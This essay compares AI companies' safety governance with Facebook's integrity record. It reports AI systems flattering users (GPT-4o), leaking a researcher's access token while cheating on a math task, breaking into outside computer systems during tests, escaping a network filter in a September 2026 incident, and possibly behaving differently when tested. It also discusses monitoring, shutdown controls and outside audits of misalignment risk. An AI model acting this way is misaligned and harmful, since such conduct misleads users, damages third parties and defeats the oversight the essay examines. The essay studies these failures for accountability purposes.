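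Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the company had no formal test for sycophancy, its usual evaluations looked good, and users in an A/B test liked the update. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that people in the A/B test had been more likely to come back to the new version daily, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found it too quick to validate users.

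This was a mild override. Managers had precise figures in favor of release and only a feeling against it, the same imbalance that Facebook's researchers faced. "Slightly off" is weak evidence against a successful test, so honest doubt about the concern explains the decision about as well as a desire for growth does. But OpenAI could have delayed the release for a week and built the missing test.

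OpenAI also reversed itself within days, while Facebook took three years to remove the angry reaction's weight. It helped that anyone could see the problem by typing a silly idea into ChatGPT and reading the praise. A model that made lonely people slightly more dependent on it over a year would not produce such obvious evidence.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to train its models away from flattery. In a longer, later account, it said it would let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B test looked good, which is the authority Facebook's integrity staff wanted. Willison (2025), a programmer who had found the first account thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure. OpenAI still faced pressure to grow. According to the Times, the head of ChatGPT set a goal in October 2025 of raising daily users by 5%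 before the end of the year.

### Economists who left and a team that dispersed

In December 2025, WIRED reported, relying mostly on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The economists who had left included Tom Cunningham, who wrote the December 2020 note on political influence at Facebook. In a parting message, he described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had widened the scope of its economic research.

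No finding that OpenAI suppressed has become public, so the allegation is much weaker than the evidence about Meta's lawyers. If it is true, engagement explains little of it, because a study of job losses doesn't call for changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI more likely wanted to avoid bad press and new laws, as with Project Mercury. Cunningham may have seen the same thing happen at both companies, or he may be unusually quick to object. Either way, his part in both cases makes the two companies' records less independent than they look.

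OpenAI's superalignment team is a closer match for Civic Integrity. The company set it up in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had then secured. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI split the remaining members among other research groups, and told Bloomberg that this would integrate their work more deeply into its research.

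Rosen had given almost the same reason for moving Civic Integrity into a larger organization. The reason has some merit, since safety staff who sit with the engineers can influence a design early. OpenAI has also continued to do safety research. But a team with its own leaders can complain more easily than scattered researchers can when the company doesn't deliver what it promised. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* placed the people who left in a line of conscientious objectors that began at Meta and Google.

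Leike's complaint also points to a conflict over chips that integrity teams hardly had. Researchers who study a feed need data and a small share of its users to test on, but safety researchers at an AI company need the same scarce chips that train the next product. Management can therefore slow their work by withholding chips, without rejecting any of their findings.

### Safety work that improves the product

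AI safety researchers have one large advantage over Facebook's integrity staff, because some of their work gives their company a better product to sell. An integrity team that proposed a fix usually had to argue for accepting a loss. In 2022, OpenAI's alignment researchers used people's ratings to train a model to follow instructions, and human judges preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large. The method became the basis of ChatGPT.

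The same method produced the flattering GPT-4o, because people rate flattery highly. Safety work therefore helps sales only when it fixes faults that customers notice and dislike. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. No business would pay for an assistant that does this, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to fix it. It has a much weaker commercial reason to fix a model that tells users what they want to hear or harms people outside the conversation.

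### The limits of testing before release

Facebook usually had to try a ranking change on live users to find out what it did. An AI company can test a model for weeks before anyone outside uses it, and safety staff can present the results when the company decides whether to release it. This gives them an earlier and clearer chance to object than Facebook's integrity staff had.

Such tests work best for common failures. If testers hold 3,000 conversations and see no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would produce 100,000 failures. Testers also have to know what to look for, as the GPT-4o update showed. And a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its assessment.

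Testing an AI model can do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the tests to the real internet. Social media offers no close parallel, because an unreleased ranking formula can't break into other systems.

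### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline. It contacted an outside chatbot through the system that looks up web addresses, to ask about a research question. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

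OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Frontier models no longer have internet access during training, a change Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

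The AI company stopped its most important development work because of a risk, before that particular escape had done any known damage, and made lasting changes afterwards. Nothing in Facebook's record is quite like this. The episode is evidence against the view that commercial pressure always wins.

Part of the explanation is that the risk threatened OpenAI directly. In July its agents had broken into accounts in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Senate was investigating. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run. It also tightened its network controls then, but a model got out a month later. Another serious break-in could have brought lawsuits or an order to stop. Facebook acted quickly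 for similar reasons when MSI began to reduce daily use in India.

The pause also delayed future products, and there is no sign that OpenAI withdrew existing ones. Losing eleven days of training matters in a close race, but it differs in kind from permanently reducing engagement. The case shows that management will pause work when it can see a danger, which may happen more often in AI than it did in social media.

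AI companies also face more legal risk for ordinary harms. Carozza and Nossel (2025) point out in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that most legal experts don't expect Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what users post, to cover what a chatbot writes. In the invented launch review, the company would therefore bear a larger share of the harm. That share falls again for the largest disasters. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth, so even strict liability would give it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

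### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train or release more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. Facebook never published a comparable limit on what it would launch. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to stop even if its competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new version provides for a delay only if the company's leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

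Kaplan's argument could be sincere and correct. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the world may be in more danger. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, and a company that cared only about revenue would make it too. A promise to stop matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that became more likely. The withdrawal resembles Facebook's decision to end user votes more than the override of a particular proposal, since there is no public record of safety staff asking for a pause and management refusing.

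Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he listed safety measures that had been expensive for the company, including strict biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model and support for a California safety law. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, agrees that the measures were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

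OpenAI paused in September although no public promise clearly required it to, while Anthropic had made such a promise and dropped it. Published commitments are therefore a poor guide to what a company will do. They are still useful because outsiders can see when a company abandons one. When Facebook quietly withdrew a safeguard, outsiders learned of it only if someone leaked a memo.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can weaken its framework, but must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded with separate documents. OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of its older internal policy, which also includes practices the law doesn't require. One complaint Mowshowitz lists is that Anthropic's legal framework is weaker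 than its voluntary policy and doesn't restrict how the company uses models internally. If so, the promises a regulator can enforce are the less demanding ones, similar to what Citron and Waldman feared would happen in trust and safety.

### What outside reviewers could check

Outside review of safety claims has gone further in AI than it did in social media before the lawsuits. Much of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

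METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk. The first row below comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the second from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and the third from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

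| Anthropic's report | What METR could use | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February 2026 | The report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Only the internal version of the report | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| Automated research, August 2026 | A private version and extensive internal data | Risk low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

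Anthropic had raised its own estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. In the misalignment review, published in October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the new rating but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

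The three reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent but could not check the facts behind it, because they saw only the report and not the underlying records. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company had also given written answers and let METR interview staff. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

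Greater access has come with less disclosure. Anthropic opened far more of its data to METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR could at least tell readers that something important was missing. But readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself said could plausibly be read in several ways.

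One of the clearest benefits of outside review is that it gives a company a reason to check its own files carefully first. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR to review, it discovered a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

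In September 2026, Amodei promised METR or a similar group continuous access like an employee's, and compared the arrangement to government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, has social ties to AI companies' staff, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. The objection about access is right, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and it repeats the warning about "independence by permission" in Meta's election studies. The objection about social ties is weaker, because METR has twice said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

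### Remedies borrowed from social media

Facebook's critics wanted safety staff to report to someone other than the people responsible for growth or politics. OpenAI has tried a version of this. Since 2024, its board's safety and security committee has had the power to delay a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever used that power. An unused veto can still change what staff propose, but outsiders can't distinguish it from an ineffective one. The committee also meets only occasionally, while most overrides happen in routine decisions like the one on GPT-4o.

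Protected publication would let researchers release findings that management dislikes. AI companies do publish embarrassing material, including Anthropic's account of its break-ins and OpenAI's reports on misbehaving models. But they choose what to release, as Twitter did before its sale, and a new owner or a planned stock offering can change what they choose. The closest existing protection is METR's right to say that Anthropic has removed something, but METR is an outside organization. Companies could give their own researchers a similar right to say publicly that a study exists, even if its details stay secret.

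Whistleblowers have gained more protection. In 2024 OpenAI stopped enforcing agreements that had barred former employees from criticizing it, after the terms became public. California's law now forbids large developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires an anonymous channel for such reports inside the company. It defines catastrophic narrowly, as roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither Hitzig's worry about advertising nor Cunningham's about economic research would qualify. The law therefore protects people who warn of the dangers that least resemble those of social media. It is hard to judge how well the law works because anonymous reports aren't public.

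Outside audit has the best record so far, since it has both produced public criticism and found something the company had missed. Its weakness is that it depends on the company's agreement. The auditor in Meta's settlement with the states has access that Meta can't simply withdraw, but only to check compliance with the settlement. An AI auditor with a similar legal right could examine the records behind a risk report without the company's permission.

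One of Hitzig's three proposals is a board of experts and users' representatives with binding power over how a company uses conversations for advertising. She cites Meta's Oversight Board as a partial precedent. Gizmodo objects that Meta has routinely ignored that board. Carozza and Nossel, who sit on it, credit Meta as the only social media company to accept real outside oversight. The Oversight Board mostly rules on individual posts, so even if Meta had followed every ruling, its ranking formula would not have changed. OpenAI's council on mental health can only advise the company.

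Her second proposal is to put users' data under a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act for them. She points to MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health records. This could work for deciding who sees a user's conversations with a chatbot, but it would do little about a chatbot that flatters people, because flattery doesn't require selling or sharing data.

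The third would change the incentive itself by adding a surcharge for businesses that use AI to replace paid work. The money would fund free access for everyone else, much as American telecom companies pay into a fund for rural service. An AI company funded this way would have less reason to keep free users talking. But if only one company added the surcharge, it would lose business customers to cheaper rivals, so the plan would probably need a law that applied to all AI companies.
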